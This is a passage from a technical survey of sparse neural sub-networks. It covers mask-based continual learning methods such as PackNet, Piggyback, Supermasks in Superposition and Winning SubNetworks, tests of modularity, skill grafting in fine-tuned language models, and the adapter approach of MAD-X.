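Iofinova and colleagues fine-tuned ten of the datasets at a low learning rate and the other two at a rate ten times higher. The six failures are the six smallest of those ten, with between 2,040 and 19,850 training images. A trained network that suddenly loses 90% of its weights has to adjust the rest, and it can adjust them only a little on a small dataset at a low learning rate. The gradual methods make that adjustment on ImageNet, before the transfer. Iofinova and colleagues likewise suggest that the retrained weights hold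 useful information that the mask lacks.

Another of their tests shows how much a transferred ticket depends on retraining. They trained only a new output layer and froze the rest of the network. On a dataset of pet photographs, the dense network reached 92.6% accuracy, while the masked network reached 79.4% at 80% sparsity, 43.8% at 90% and 15.9% at 95%. Iofinova and colleagues note that this is not a criticism of the method, because its purpose is to find a sub-network for further training.

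Training a new output layer on top of their 90% sparse models also took only 28–50% of the time that the dense network needed, on an ordinary processor with software written to skip zeros. Scattered zeros can therefore save time with the right software, at least when the sparse part of the network only has to run, not learn.

### What kind of reuse this is

A transferred ticket gives each task the same starting mask and weights, and training then changes the weights to suit that task, as in ordinary fine-tuning of a dense model. The experiments above test a sub-network only on the task it was just trained for, so they are no evidence that BERT's universal sub-network, once trained to spot duplicate questions, can still judge grammar or fill in hidden words.

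Each task therefore needs its own trained copy of the subnetwork. At 70% sparsity, BERT-base keeps about 33 million weights, so ten tasks need about 330 million. That is less than a third of what ten dense copies would take, but three times the size of one dense BERT. The copies share only the mask. Keeping several tasks in one network requires a way to protect the weights that earlier tasks use.

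The alternative is a sparse update, which trains some weights and leaves the others in place. In *SliceFine*, Kowsher, Polat and colleagues (2026) argue that in a pretrained network almost any sufficiently wide block of rows or columns can adapt the model to a new task, provided the other weights stay frozen at their pretrained values. Random masks had failed badly in BERT, but there the weights outside the mask were set to zero.

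## Keeping one mask per task in a shared network

Training a network on a new task changes the weights that an earlier task depends on, and accuracy on the earlier task often drops sharply, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In *Supermasks in Superposition*, Wortsman, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) split CIFAR-100 into twenty tasks of five classes each and trained one small ResNet-18 on them in turn, with a separate output layer for each task. Its average accuracy over all twenty tasks was 24.5%, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. Separate networks, one per task, averaged 91.6%.

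Some methods reduce forgetting by adding a penalty for changes that would disturb the old tasks, but nobody can say in advance how much accuracy will still be lost. Masks can prevent the loss entirely:

1. Find a mask for the new task. If the design trains weights at all, train only those that no earlier task uses.
2. Freeze every weight in the mask.
3. Save the mask, together with an output layer for the task.
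4. To run a task, apply its mask, so that all other weights are zero, and use its output layer.

Later training cannot change a frozen weight, and the old task's mask removes every weight that later tasks add. The old task's outputs therefore stay exactly the same.

Unlike a sparse update, each of these sub-networks works alone. But none of the four designs below tests whether its sub-networks are winning tickets.

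### PackNet: prune, freeze and refill

In *PackNet*, Mallya and Lazebnik (2017) started with a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet. They removed the smallest 50% or 75% of the weights in each layer, retrained the rest for ten epochs and froze them. They then trained the removed weights, starting from zero, on a second task, with the frozen weights still in use. Next, they removed 75% of the newly trained weights, retrained the remaining quarter and froze those too, which left the removed weights free for a third task.

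In this invented layer of eight weights, the first task keeps four weights and each later task adds one.

| Weight | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First task to use it | 1 | 3 | 1 | free | 2 | 1 | free | 1 |
| Mask for task 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mask for task 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mask for task 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

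Each task uses all the weights of the tasks before it, whether they help or not.

Mallya and Lazebnik added three tasks to VGG-16: recognising bird species, car models and flower types. When they pruned 75% at every stage, the average errors over all six task orders were 25.0%, 15.8% and 9.8%. Separate fine-tuned networks had errors of 22.6%, 14.0% and 8.7%. Training only a new output layer for each task gave much higher errors, including 56.4% on cars. The main loss on the original task came from the initial pruning, which raised ImageNet error from 28.4% to 30.9%. Learning without Forgetting, a penalty-based method, raised it to 39.2%.

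Pruning whole filters would let the program run all the tasks at once on the same image. With individual weights pruned, it has to run the network once per task, since each mask changes what every filter computes. But Mallya and Lazebnik could remove only about 30% of the filters without a large loss on ImageNet, and most of these were in the fully connected layers. Pruning filters gave an error of 34.8% on cars, against 14.0% for pruning individual weights.

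### How free capacity runs out

VGG-16 has about 134 million weights outside its output layer. Pruning half of them after training on ImageNet leaves 67 million free. The second task trains all of these but keeps a quarter, which leaves 50 million. If each later task also keeps a quarter of the weights it trains, the third leaves about 38 million free and the fourth about 28 million. After thirty added tasks, only about 12,000 would be free.

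Accuracy starts to fall much earlier. The error on cars was 16.0% when cars came first among the three added tasks, 18.3% when second and 19.9% when third. Mallya and Lazebnik therefore recommend adding the hardest or least related task first, which requires knowing the tasks in advance.

Task order matters more in smaller networks. *Piggyback* (Mallya, Davis and Lazebnik, 2018) used PackNet to add five tasks to each of three networks. Moving the bird task from first to last raised its error by 7 points in VGG-16, 9 in ResNet-50 and 11 in DenseNet-121, the smallest of the three.

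### Piggyback: change the mask and leave the weights alone

The Piggyback method keeps the weights of an ImageNet-trained network fixed and learns, for each new task, only which of them to switch off. Because adding a task doesn't train any weights, the network cannot run out of free ones.

Every weight w gets an extra trainable number r, which starts at 0.01. The mask keeps the weight if r is at least 0.005, so at first it keeps everything. The gradient of the loss with respect to the mask entry is g × w × x, where x is the signal entering the connection and g is the gradient at the unit it leads to. Training uses this gradient to update r, ignoring the threshold. Suppose w is 0.5, x is 1 and g is 0.2. The gradient for the mask entry is then 0.1, and a plain gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers r from 0.01 to 0, which switches the weight off. After training, only the mask needs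 saving.

Mallya and colleagues compared the two methods on VGG-16. The table gives error rates in per cent, with tasks added to PackNet in the order shown and in reverse.

| Task | New output layer only | PackNet | PackNet, reverse order | Piggyback | Separate network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 36.5 | 22.3 | 29.7 | 21.0 | 21.3 |
| Cars | 54.7 | 15.8 | 21.7 | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Flowers | 20.0 | 10.3 | 10.3 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
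| Paintings (who is the artist?) | 49.5 | 32.8 | 31.5 | 29.9 | 29.8 |
| Sketches | 58.5 | 28.6 | 24.9 | 22.7 | 23.5 |

Piggyback matched the accuracy of separate networks, and the order of the tasks made no difference because each mask is independent of the others. The masks were far from sparse, switching off 4.5% of the weights for flowers and 34% for paintings.

The method does less well in deeper networks. In ResNet-50, its error on paintings was 28.7%, compared with 24.4% for a separate network. Letting each task also train its own normalisation settings cut the error to 25.9% and added about 1 MB. On the Visual Decathlon, a standard set of ten image tasks, Piggyback scored 2,838 points with 1.28 times the storage of one network, while ten separately fine-tuned networks scored 2,500.

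Piggyback relies heavily on its starting network. When ResNet-50 had random weights instead of ImageNet-trained ones, its error on bird classification rose from 18.4% to 66.2%. What is learned for one added task also cannot help with another, because each mask is applied only to the original weights.

### Supermasks in Superposition: masks over random weights

Mallya and colleagues' random ResNet-50 had reached only 28.5% accuracy on ImageNet, but Wortsman and colleagues still built their method on a random network. The weights in each layer have the same size and random signs, and they never change. Edge-popup, which got 68.6% on ImageNet from equal-sized weights, finds a mask for each task. The double-scoring method of Christopherson and colleagues might make the search for masks more reliable.

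In its largest test, "Supermasks in Superposition" split ImageNet into 100 tasks of ten classes each and used one ResNet-50 for all of them. BatchE, the method it was compared with, trains the weights on the first task, then learns a small set of factors to rescale them for each later task.

| Method | Average accuracy | Storage for all 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 92.6% | 10,223 MB |
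| Supermasks, largest masks | 89.6% | 195 MB |
| Supermasks, medium masks | 88.7% | 101 MB |
| Supermasks, smallest masks | 86.4% | 66 MB |
| BatchE | 81.5% | 125 MB |

The medium masks for all 100 tasks take about as much storage as a single ordinary ResNet-50. The weights don't need to be stored, because a program can regenerate them from the random seed.

In this design, masks from earlier tasks can also help a little with later ones. On the twenty CIFAR-100 tasks, starting each mask search from the average of the earlier masks made training faster and raised accuracy from 89.6% to 91.7%, matching the accuracy of separate networks.

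### Winning SubNetworks: reuse some of the earlier weights

PackNet makes each task use everything that came before, and the two methods with fixed weights never learn new ones. Winning SubNetworks, introduced by Kang, Mina and colleagues (2022), in *Forget-free Continual Learning with Winning Subnetworks*, falls between them. It trains weights and scores together:

1. For the current task, keep the c% of weights in each layer with the highest scores.
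2. Update all the scores, so that the mask can change.
3. Update the weights by θ ← θ − η (g ⊙ (1 − M)), where η is the learning rate, g the gradient and M a mask of every weight that any earlier task uses.
4. When training ends, add the new mask to M.

If two earlier tasks have the masks (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), then M is (1, 0, 1, 1) and only the second weight can change. The new task can use any of the other three weights at their frozen values or leave them out. The method does not prune repeatedly or return weights to earlier values, so each task takes one training run, and the link to winning tickets is weaker than the method's name suggests.

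*Forget-free Continual Learning with Soft-Winning SubNetworks* (Kang, Yoon and colleagues, 2023), an extended study, compared the methods on ten versions of MNIST, each with its pixels scrambled differently, five unrelated image datasets, and 100 tasks of recognising handwritten characters. The figures in brackets are the storage used, as a share of that of one dense network.

| Method | Scrambled digits | Five datasets | 100 character tasks |
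|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 97.4% (1,000%) | 93.4% (500%) | 82.1% (10,000%) |
| One network trained in turn | 78.2% (100%) | 80.1% (100%) | 44.5% (100%) |
| PackNet | 96.4% (96%) | 92.8% (83%) | 30.7% (399%) |
| Supermasks in Superposition | 96.3% (123%) | 93.3% (104%) | 58.1% (407%) |
| Winning SubNetworks, c = 5% | 95.7% (26%) | 91.6% (17%) | 87.3% (80%) |
| Winning SubNetworks, c = 30% | 96.4% (78%) | 93.2% (62%) | 81.9% (102%) |

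With five or ten tasks, the mask methods perform about equally well, and Winning SubNetworks mainly saves space. They differ more on the 100 character tasks, where PackNet does worse than a network with no protection, as a count of free weights would predict. On these tasks c = 5% beats c = 30%, probably because large masks use up the free weights after a few tasks. If each task's weights were chosen independently, a share of (1 − c)ᵗ would still be free after t tasks. After ten tasks, that is 3% at c = 30% and 60% at c = 5%.

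In practice, the masks overlap more than independent masks would. Ten independent masks at c = 5% would together use 40% of the weights, but on the scrambled digits the whole system took only 26% of one network's storage, so later tasks must have reused many weights from earlier ones.

The storage figures for the two competing methods look too high. PackNet's own scheme for recording masks needs 7 bits per weight for 100 tasks, or 22% of the storage for a network with 32-bit weights, and the supermask method does not need to store its random weights.

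Kang and colleagues also found that a sub-network can overfit when a new task has only a few examples. To address this, they use a soft mask, which gives the less important weights random mask values between 0 and 1 instead of removing them. Only those weights adapt to the new classes. *Continual Learning* (2023), from the same line of work, extends the approach to video.

### Guessing the task when nobody names it

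PackNet, Piggyback and Winning SubNetworks all require someone to say which task an input belongs to. Wortsman and colleagues found a way around this. A network with the right mask should give a confident answer, and one with the wrong mask an uncertain one. Entropy measures the uncertainty:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability that the network gives to class i. With four classes, the prediction (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) has an entropy of 0.17, and (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) has 1.39, the maximum.

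Trying every mask and picking the one with the lowest entropy would work, but 2,500 tasks would need 2,500 runs of the network for each image. Their shortcut combines all the masks in one run:

1. Give each of the k masks a weighting α of 1/k and add the weighted masks together. A connection that half of the masks keep is then at half strength.
2. Run the image through this blended network and compute the entropy of the output.
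3. Compute how the entropy would change if each α rose slightly.
4. Choose the task whose α would lower the entropy fastest, and run the image again with that mask alone.

If the gradients for three tasks are −0.1, −0.6 and 0.2, the program chooses the second task. For tasks that are hard to tell apart, a slower version discards the worse half of the masks, recomputes the gradients and repeats until one mask is left. That takes about eleven steps for 2,500 tasks.

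On 2,500 scrambled versions of MNIST, a small network that guessed the task from a single image averaged 93.5% accuracy, compared with 94.7% for separate networks. On 36 versions of MNIST, each rotated 10 degrees more than the last, the slower method reached 96.1%, compared with 98.0% for separate networks. It needed 128 images from the same task for each guess.

Unused outputs help identify the right mask. Ordinary training pushes the outputs that match no class towards low values, and the right mask does this best on its own task's images. In a larger network with 250 scrambled tasks of ten classes each, average accuracy was 65% with 25 outputs and 96% with 200. A measure based directly on the unused outputs, instead of on entropy, raised the accuracy with 25 outputs to 91%.

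The program can use the same signal to detect a new task. If the gradients don't clearly favour any existing mask, it starts a new one. With four masks, for example, it does so when it gives the most likely mask a probability below about 28%, compared with 25% for an even split. Without task labels, even in training, accuracy stayed at about 93.5% until the program reached its limit of 2,500 masks, then fell to 92.5%.

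These tests are easier than they sound because scrambling the pixels makes each task look unlike the others, and all the tasks are equally difficult. On ImageNet, Wortsman and colleagues specified which task's mask to use. They report that inferring the task fails on harder and less uniform problems, where a network can be overconfident with the wrong mask.

### What the masks cost to store

A mask needs one bit per weight. For a network with 25 million weights, about the size of ResNet-50, each mask takes 3.1 MB, while the weights take 100 MB at 32 bits each.

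A sparse mask can take less. The minimum average number of bits per weight for a mask of density d, if the kept weights follow no pattern, is its entropy:

−d log₂ d − (1 − d) log₂ (1 − d).

At 5% density, the formula gives 0.216 + 0.070 = 0.286 bits per weight, and the mask takes about 0.9 MB. The result is the same at 95% density, so Piggyback's mask for flowers would also shrink to roughly a quarter of its size. At 50% density, compression saves nothing.

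| Stored for a network of 25 million weights | One task | 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Separate dense networks | 100 MB | 10,000 MB |
| Masks at one bit per weight | 3.1 MB | 313 MB |
| Masks at 5% density, as a list of 16-bit positions | 2.5 MB | 250 MB |
| Masks at 5% density, compressed to their entropy | 0.9 MB | 90 MB |
| PackNet's task numbers | – | 22 MB |

Every row except the first excludes the output layers and the shared weights, which take another 100 MB unless they are random. PackNet's masks are small because each contains the one before it, so they can all be rebuilt from one number per weight, giving the first task that uses it. Kang and colleagues instead write each weight's entries in all the masks as one string of bits and give the most common strings the shortest codes. For example, a weight that no task uses gets a very short code.

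Applying a mask takes little time. Wortsman and colleagues estimate that it adds about 1% to a run of ResNet-50 on a graphics processor.

### Routing the Lottery: a mask for each part of the data

*Routing the Lottery* (Stefański, Presta and Byra, 2026) uses several masks for a single task. It divides the training data into parts, such as image classes or kinds of background noise, and runs iterative magnitude pruning on each part separately, starting from the same random weights each time. It then retrains all the sub-networks together, alternating batches from the different parts, and each batch updates only the weights in its part's mask.

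In the CIFAR-10 experiment, each of the ten classes had its own mask. The table compares this approach with one ordinary pruned network and with ten separately pruned networks, all at 25% sparsity.

| | Masks per class | One network | Ten networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.781 | 0.711 | 0.712 |
| Precision | 0.282 | 0.479 | 0.233 |
| Recall | 0.821 | 0.480 | 0.701 |
| Weights kept | 103,000 | 94,000 | 944,000 |

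Recall is the share of a class's images that the network assigns to that class, and precision is the share of the images assigned to that class that belong to it. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of other images that the network correctly leaves out of the class.

The comparison with one network is uneven because the tasks differ. According to the appendix, each mask in the first column belongs to a yes-or-no detector ("cat or not?") trained on equal numbers of positive and negative examples, while the single network picks one of ten classes. A detector with a recall of 0.821 and a balanced accuracy of 0.781 wrongly accepts 26% of images from other classes. A cat image therefore triggers an average of more than two of the nine detectors for other classes, which explains the low precision. Stefański and colleagues call this a trade-off and suggest that adjusting the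 detectors' thresholds could recover precision.

The ten separate networks are also yes-or-no detectors, so they make a fairer comparison. The shared masks beat them by 7 points of balanced accuracy at 25% sparsity, but by only about 1 point at 75% (0.772 against 0.760). At 75%, the advantage is mostly in size, since the shared network has 38,000 weights and the separate networks have 314,000 in total.

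It is also unclear how to use the detectors on an unlabelled photograph. Stefański and colleagues say the program selects a mask by context, such as "label or environment", but for CIFAR-10 the label is what the detectors are meant to predict. Their appendices describe the training in detail but give no method for choosing a mask at test time.

Choosing a mask by task makes more sense in the speech experiment, because a device might know where it is. The goal was to remove background noise from recordings, with one mask each for indoor, outdoor and transport noise. The score is the improvement in the ratio of speech to noise, in decibels. At 25% sparsity the three masks scored 7.248 and a single mask 6.885. At 75% sparsity the scores were 6.992 and 6.967, and the three masks together kept 12,300 weights against 9,300 for the single mask. The reported scores don't include the spread between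 repeated runs, so a difference of 0.025 decibels is not evidence that separate masks help.

Stefański and colleagues also describe a failure they call subnetwork collapse. On CIFAR-10, accuracy held until about 70–80% sparsity, then dropped sharply as the overlap between masks rose. They measure the overlap between two masks as the number of weights kept by both divided by the number kept by either, so masks that keep weights 1 to 4 and 3 to 6 overlap by 2/6, or 0.33. They propose overlap as a warning sign of collapse that needs no labelled data.

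Two of the paper's own results make this less convincing. The first comes from networks trained to reproduce single photographs, with a mask for each region of the picture. One passage of the appendix reports that overlap between masks falls towards zero when quality collapses, and another reports that it rises. At 50% sparsity, the network best reproduced the regions whose masks overlapped most. The second result is the weight counts on CIFAR-10. If 38,000 is the number of weights that at least one mask uses at 75% sparsity, then any two masks of about 31,000 weights share at least 24,000 of them, so the masks would be mostly the same even before the supposed collapse.

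Heavy sharing can make it harder to add a task later. This method freezes no weights, so a weight in several masks changes with every batch from each part of the data that uses it. That works because all the parts are present throughout retraining. Stefański and colleagues did not test adding a new kind of noise afterwards. Training the shared weights on it could damage the existing subnetworks, and avoiding that would require freezing those weights, as PackNet does, or retraining everything on the old data as well.

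## Testing whether a sub-network does one job

The designs in the previous section keep tasks separate by giving each one its own mask during training. An ordinary network trains on everything at once, without masks, and may not develop a separate part for each function. Without that separation, a part can't safely be removed, moved or combined with others, because other functions may rely on it.

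### The test

Researchers look for such a part by searching for a mask after training has ended:

1. Train the whole network on the full problem, then freeze its weights.
2. Choose a sub-task, such as the addition questions in a set of arithmetic questions. Learn a mask that keeps as few weights as possible while the network can still do the sub-task.
3. Apply the mask and check that the sub-network does the sub-task but fails at others (sufficiency).
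4. Invert the mask, which removes the part and keeps everything else, and check that only the sub-task suffers (removal).
5. Check that the same weights do the sub-task wherever it occurs (reuse).

Here are some invented accuracies for a network that does two sub-tasks, A and B, after a search for A's part.

| What the network contains | Only A's part: A, B | A's part removed: A, B |
|---|---|---|
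| A separate part for A | 100%, 0% | 0%, 100% |
| One part that does both | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% |
| A separate part for A, and a spare copy | 100%, 0% | 100%, 100% |

The procedure comes largely from *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020). Like the mask training of Zhou and colleagues, the search keeps the weights fixed and adjusts each weight's probability of being kept. Each probability is 1/(1 + e^(−l)) for a trainable number l and starts at 0.9. The search trains l to reduce the loss plus a penalty for keeping weights, then keeps the weights whose probability is above one half. The masks contain only zeros and ones, because fractions would let the search rescale weights and so change what the network computes.

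If the penalty is too weak, unnecessary weights stay in and the sub-tasks seem to share more than they do, but if it is too strong, the search removes weights that the sub-task needs. Csordás and colleagues set its strength by training a mask on the full problem, raising the penalty until accuracy began to fall, then easing it slightly.

### Separate parts, but little reuse

Csordás and colleagues used two arithmetic problems on which guessing is right 1% of the time. In the first, a network adds or multiplies two numbers, and an extra input specifies which. It gives the last two digits of the answer. In the second, it computes two separate sums, a + b and c + d, each with its own inputs and outputs. They tested a feedforward network, which passes signals straight from input to output, and an LSTM, which works over several time steps and carries a memory between them.

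| Network | Part | Only this part: own sub-task, other sub-task | Part removed: own sub-task, other sub-task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | Addition | 100%, 0% | 13%, 69% |
| Feedforward | Multiplication | 100%, 1% | 17%, 20% |
| LSTM | Addition | 100%, 3% | 2%, 6% |
| LSTM | Multiplication | 100%, 2% | 2%, 1% |
| Feedforward | First sum | 100%, 1% | 20%, 94% |
| LSTM | First sum | 100%, 1% | 2%, 100% |

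Every part passed the sufficiency test. Addition and multiplication mostly failed the removal test, and in the LSTM, removing the weights for either operation destroyed both. The two operations shared many weights, especially in the first and last layers, where they use the same inputs and outputs.

The two sums had the opposite problem, because the network had learned addition twice, in separate parts. Removing the part for the first sum hardly affected the second. To check that the search could detect sharing, Csordás and colleagues edited a trained network so that both sums reached the hidden layers through identical weights. The search then found almost complete sharing in those layers.

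Another experiment makes the removal test harder to interpret. When one sum's weights were removed only from the hidden layers, leaving the first and last layers whole, the network still got about 90% of answers right on both sums. It seems to contain several routes to the same answer, and the search had found just one of them.

Csordás and colleagues also found little reuse when they trained one network on eleven scrambled versions of MNIST in turn. A new first layer is enough to undo the scrambling, so the versions could share all the later layers. But the overlap between the weights used for different versions stayed below 20% while there were still free weights. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the difficulty is routing. To reuse a part, a network must bring different signals to the same weights in the same form, but it can only move signals through weights that also transform them.

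They found a similar pattern in SCAN, a set of commands such as "jump twice" that a network must translate into lists of actions. They trained the network on every kind of command, then searched for a mask using examples in which "jump" appeared only by itself. Other commands in those examples still required "twice", so a general rule for it would have survived the search. But the sub-network did badly on combinations with "jump", and the search had removed almost half of the output weights for that action. The network had apparently learned some weights for particular combinations.

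### More structure in images and sentences

In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) looked for the steps within a single task. Their networks had to pick the odd one out of four images. In one version, three images showed one shape inside another and touching it, and the fourth broke this rule. A network could solve the task by checking "inside" and "touching" separately, or by matching whole images to a learned template.

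After training the network, researchers searched it for a sub-network that checks "inside" and tested that sub-network on two sets of puzzles. The odd image failed only on "inside" in the first set and only on "touching" in the second. In an invented example, the sub-network scores 95% on the first set and 30% on the second, a difference of +65 points, and the rest of the network scores 35% and 90%, a difference of −55. If the network matches templates instead, both differences should be near zero.

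The experiments on images used ResNet-50 and Wide ResNet-50, with tasks that paired two of three visual rules ("inside", "touching" and the number of shapes). The language experiments used BERT-small, a four-layer version of BERT, with rules about whether particular words in a sentence are singular or plural. The difference for the extracted part was significantly above zero in all 16 combinations of network, task and rule. The difference after removal was significant at the 5% level in only eight, including three of BERT-small's four. In one task, ResNet-50 had a removable part for "touching", while its handling of number seemed to be spread more widely.

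Lepori and colleagues also measured the overlap between masks in one ResNet-50, on the scale Stefański and colleagues used, where 1 means identical masks. The masks from three searches for "inside" overlapped by 0.96–0.99, depending on the layer, and those from three searches for number by only 0.13–0.52. The weights common to all the "inside" masks and those common to all the number masks overlapped by 0.03–0.32. Starting from pretrained weights made the separation more consistent in BERT-small but not in ResNet-50.

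The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both found separate parts, and the negative result of Csordás and colleagues is mainly about reuse, which Lepori and colleagues did not test. Each network that Lepori and colleagues trained learned one pair of rules, so their experiments cannot show whether one "inside" part would serve two different tasks. They also point out that, on SCAN, Csordás and colleagues searched with whole subsets of the data and never looked for a part that performs one step, such as "repeat".

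The choice of search settings in *Break It Down* also favoured a positive result. For each rule in each network, Lepori and colleagues tried 24 combinations of settings and kept the one that produced the sub-network whose removal was most selective on validation examples. The results therefore show the cleanest division the search found, which may not be how the network usually divides the work.

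### When the search creates the part

The main weakness of the method is that the search might assemble a function the trained network never used, since some masks perform well even in untrained networks. The control is to run the same search on an untrained network of the same shape, where any function it finds must come from the search rather than from training.

Lepori and colleagues ran this control, and the sufficiency test failed it in ResNet-50 because parts extracted from an untrained network also did better on their own rule than on the other. The trained network did not differ significantly from the untrained one on any of the six rules. Removal was more informative. In the untrained ResNet-50, removing a part reduced accuracy on both rules to chance. In the untrained BERT-small, it often left accuracy higher on the target rule than on the other, the reverse of what removing a separate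 part would produce. After removal, the trained networks differed significantly from the untrained ones for three of ResNet-50's six rules and all four of BERT-small's.

This control was still a little lenient because it reused the settings chosen for the trained networks. A stricter version would also pick the best of 24 settings for each untrained network.

Csordás and colleagues checked for the same problem by applying a mask to about half of a network's layers and leaving the others whole. If the search had built a new function, the masked layers would probably no longer work with the unmasked ones. Accuracy fell only slightly in almost every case. The main exception was a large feedforward network on the two sums, perhaps because masking had cut some of its redundant paths in half.

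*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) proposes a harder test, which is to set some of the removed weights to partial strength, say 40%, instead of zero. If those weights play no part in the task, this should do no harm. The paper argues that a learned mask is very unlikely to pass, because it was trained only with those weights fully off, and that the sub-network is therefore unlikely to be the mechanism the network uses.

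### The shared part of a navigation agent

In *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation*, Liu, Laux and colleagues (2026) applied a similar mask search to a network that steers a simulated underwater vehicle towards a named species, such as a crab or an octopus. The network had learned by trial and error to estimate the reward for each action. It has one input per species, set to 1 for the current target and 0 for the others. The team also tested a simpler agent that collects objects of a named colour on a grid.

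| | Grid | Underwater |
|---|---|---|
| Weights that no task needed | 12.8% | 33.4% |
| Of the rest, used by every task | 96.8% | 98.2% |
| Of the rest, specific to one task | 1.58% | 1.45% |
| Task-specific weights attached to the task inputs | 81% | 85% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the network shares nearly everything across tasks and uses the task inputs to tell them apart. This much sharing is plausible because every task involves the same steering with the same controls. But the result in the last row follows partly from the method. During the search for the crab mask, the octopus input is always 0, so the weights attached to it carry no signal and the penalty removes them. Such weights would look task-specific in almost any network with this kind of input.

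The sharing figures are also uncertain. In the grid experiment, the search removed only an eighth of the weights, and a weak penalty makes tasks seem to share more. The underwater agent was poorly trained and performed about equally on all its tasks, so there was little specialised behaviour for a sub-network to preserve. Removing the task-input weights from the full network would be a direct test, but Liu and colleagues leave it to future work.

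### Removing one piece at a time

Researchers can avoid a mask search by removing pieces one at a time and measuring how much the model's scores fall. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that switching off one attention head in Llama-3.2-3B, a language model, lowered its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 60.4% to 23.7%. Its scores on school mathematics, coding and rhyming fell by less than 1.5 points. These results don't identify the head's job, because the knowledge tests whose scores dropped are all multiple-choice. The head may process the answer format rather than store knowledge.

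Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, removed weights one at a time from a small network that computes five functions of two 7-bit numbers, a and b: a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). For each function, they kept the quarter of each layer's weights whose removal changed that function's output most, excluding weights with no effect.

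Training the network with a penalty on the absolute size of its weights, which drives many of them to zero, made the sub-networks smaller and more specialised, mainly in the deeper layers. In the last hidden layer, a score for how much each weight's effect is concentrated on one function rose from 0.28 without the penalty to 0.88 with a moderately strong one.

Shi and colleagues then combined the parts without retraining. They ran the addition part on a and b, rounded its output to ones and zeros, and fed the result to the multiplication part together with a. At the two strongest penalties they showed, this computed a(a + b) about as accurately as the full network, or better. Computing it as a² + ab also worked.

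This is the clearest evidence here that extracted parts can work as building blocks. But the researchers decided which part to run next and converted each output into a valid input, so the network did not have to solve the routing problem that Csordás and colleagues identified. The accuracy measure also counts individual bits, and guessing would get many of them right.

### Grafting a fine-tuned skill

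In a pretrained model, the question changes from which weights do a job to which changes taught the model to do it. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, answered it by grafting. They fine-tuned a model in full, then copied a few of the new values into the original model:

θ_graft = θ_pre + γ ⊙ (θ_ft − θ_pre),

where γ is a mask. If three weights go from (1.0, 0.5, −0.3) to (1.4, 0.6, −0.2) in fine-tuning and the mask is (1, 0, 0), the grafted model has (1.4, 0.5, −0.3). The graft is a sparse update that needs no further training.

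They began with a mask that selected the weights that had moved furthest, then adjusted it with 100 steps of gradient descent. In RoBERTa-base, a relative of BERT with about 100 million weights, grafting at most 0.01% of them (fewer than 8,500) recovered at least 95% of the fine-tuned accuracy on every task when there were 4,096 training examples. The unadjusted mask worked much less well with so few weights.

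The 95% figure slightly overstates how well grafting works, because it includes accuracy that guessing would achieve. On QNLI, the fine-tuned model scored 88.0% and the grafted one 84.7%. Guessing gets about 50%, so the graft kept about 91% of the improvement over guessing. The grafted models' confidence also matched their accuracy more closely. On tasks with pairs of sentences, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 13.2 points for the fine-tuned models and 3.6 for the grafted ones.

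The sub-network needs the rest of the pretrained model to work. When Panigrahi and colleagues set the other weights to zero, even masks that kept 90% of the weights failed without retraining. The result also depends on the optimizer. Models fine-tuned on one task with AdamW, a variant of Adam, had no good sparse graft unless training included a penalty on how far the weights moved.

A few weights may be enough for a skill even if training changes many more. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, found that reinforcement learning changed about 5–30% of a language model's weights. That share is hundreds of times the share in a graft, but it includes every weight that changed, whether or not the skill needed it.

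Panigrahi and colleagues also fine-tuned one model on eight tasks together and looked for a separate graft for each task. The grafts hardly overlapped, and each helped only its own task and a few similar ones. Grafting the union of several tasks' regions kept about 70% of the accuracy gains on those tasks, and ten more steps of training raised this to about 80%. Combining the grafts therefore lost some of the gains, even though they all came from a model that had learned the tasks together.

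Training on the tasks in sequence gave a better result. Training on each new task changed only the weights in its region that no earlier task had used.

| Method | QNLI (first) | AG News (second) | SST-2 (third) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 88.0% | 93.1% | 92.1% |
| One model, all weights trained in turn | 67.5% | 87.6% | 92.0% |
| One model, separate regions | 86.5% | 90.8% | 92.5% |

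To run an earlier task, the program has to restore the pretrained values of the weights that later tasks changed, so using it still requires knowing which task each input belongs to.

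## Adding a language or a task with sparse updates

Panigrahi and colleagues took their grafts from a model trained on all its tasks together. Training each update separately, then adding whichever ones a job needs, would be more useful. Ansell and colleagues tried this to transfer tasks between languages. Many languages have some text online but no labelled examples for tasks such as marking the parts of speech in a sentence, while English has plenty of both. If one update holds what a model learns from a language's text and another holds what it learns from the English labels, adding both to the model might let it do the task in that language without any labelled examples in it, which researchers call zero-shot cross-lingual transfer.

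The usual alternative is to fine-tune the whole model on the target language's text and then on the English labels, which produces a separate model for every combination of task and language. Ansell and colleagues test four tasks and 35 languages, so covering every combination would take 140 models. Using one module per task and one per language takes 39 modules, plus one for English.

### Adapters

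The method they had to beat was MAD-X. Pfeiffer, Vulić and colleagues (2020), in *MAD-X*, built their modules from adapters, which are small layers inserted into a pretrained model while its own weights stay frozen. In each layer, an adapter computes

U × ReLU(D × h) + r,

where r is the layer's own output and h is a rescaled version of it. The matrix D shrinks the 768 numbers in h to 384, ReLU turns the negative ones into zero, and U expands the result to 768 numbers again. The procedure is:

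1. Train a language adapter for each language on unlabelled text, by hiding words and having the model guess them.
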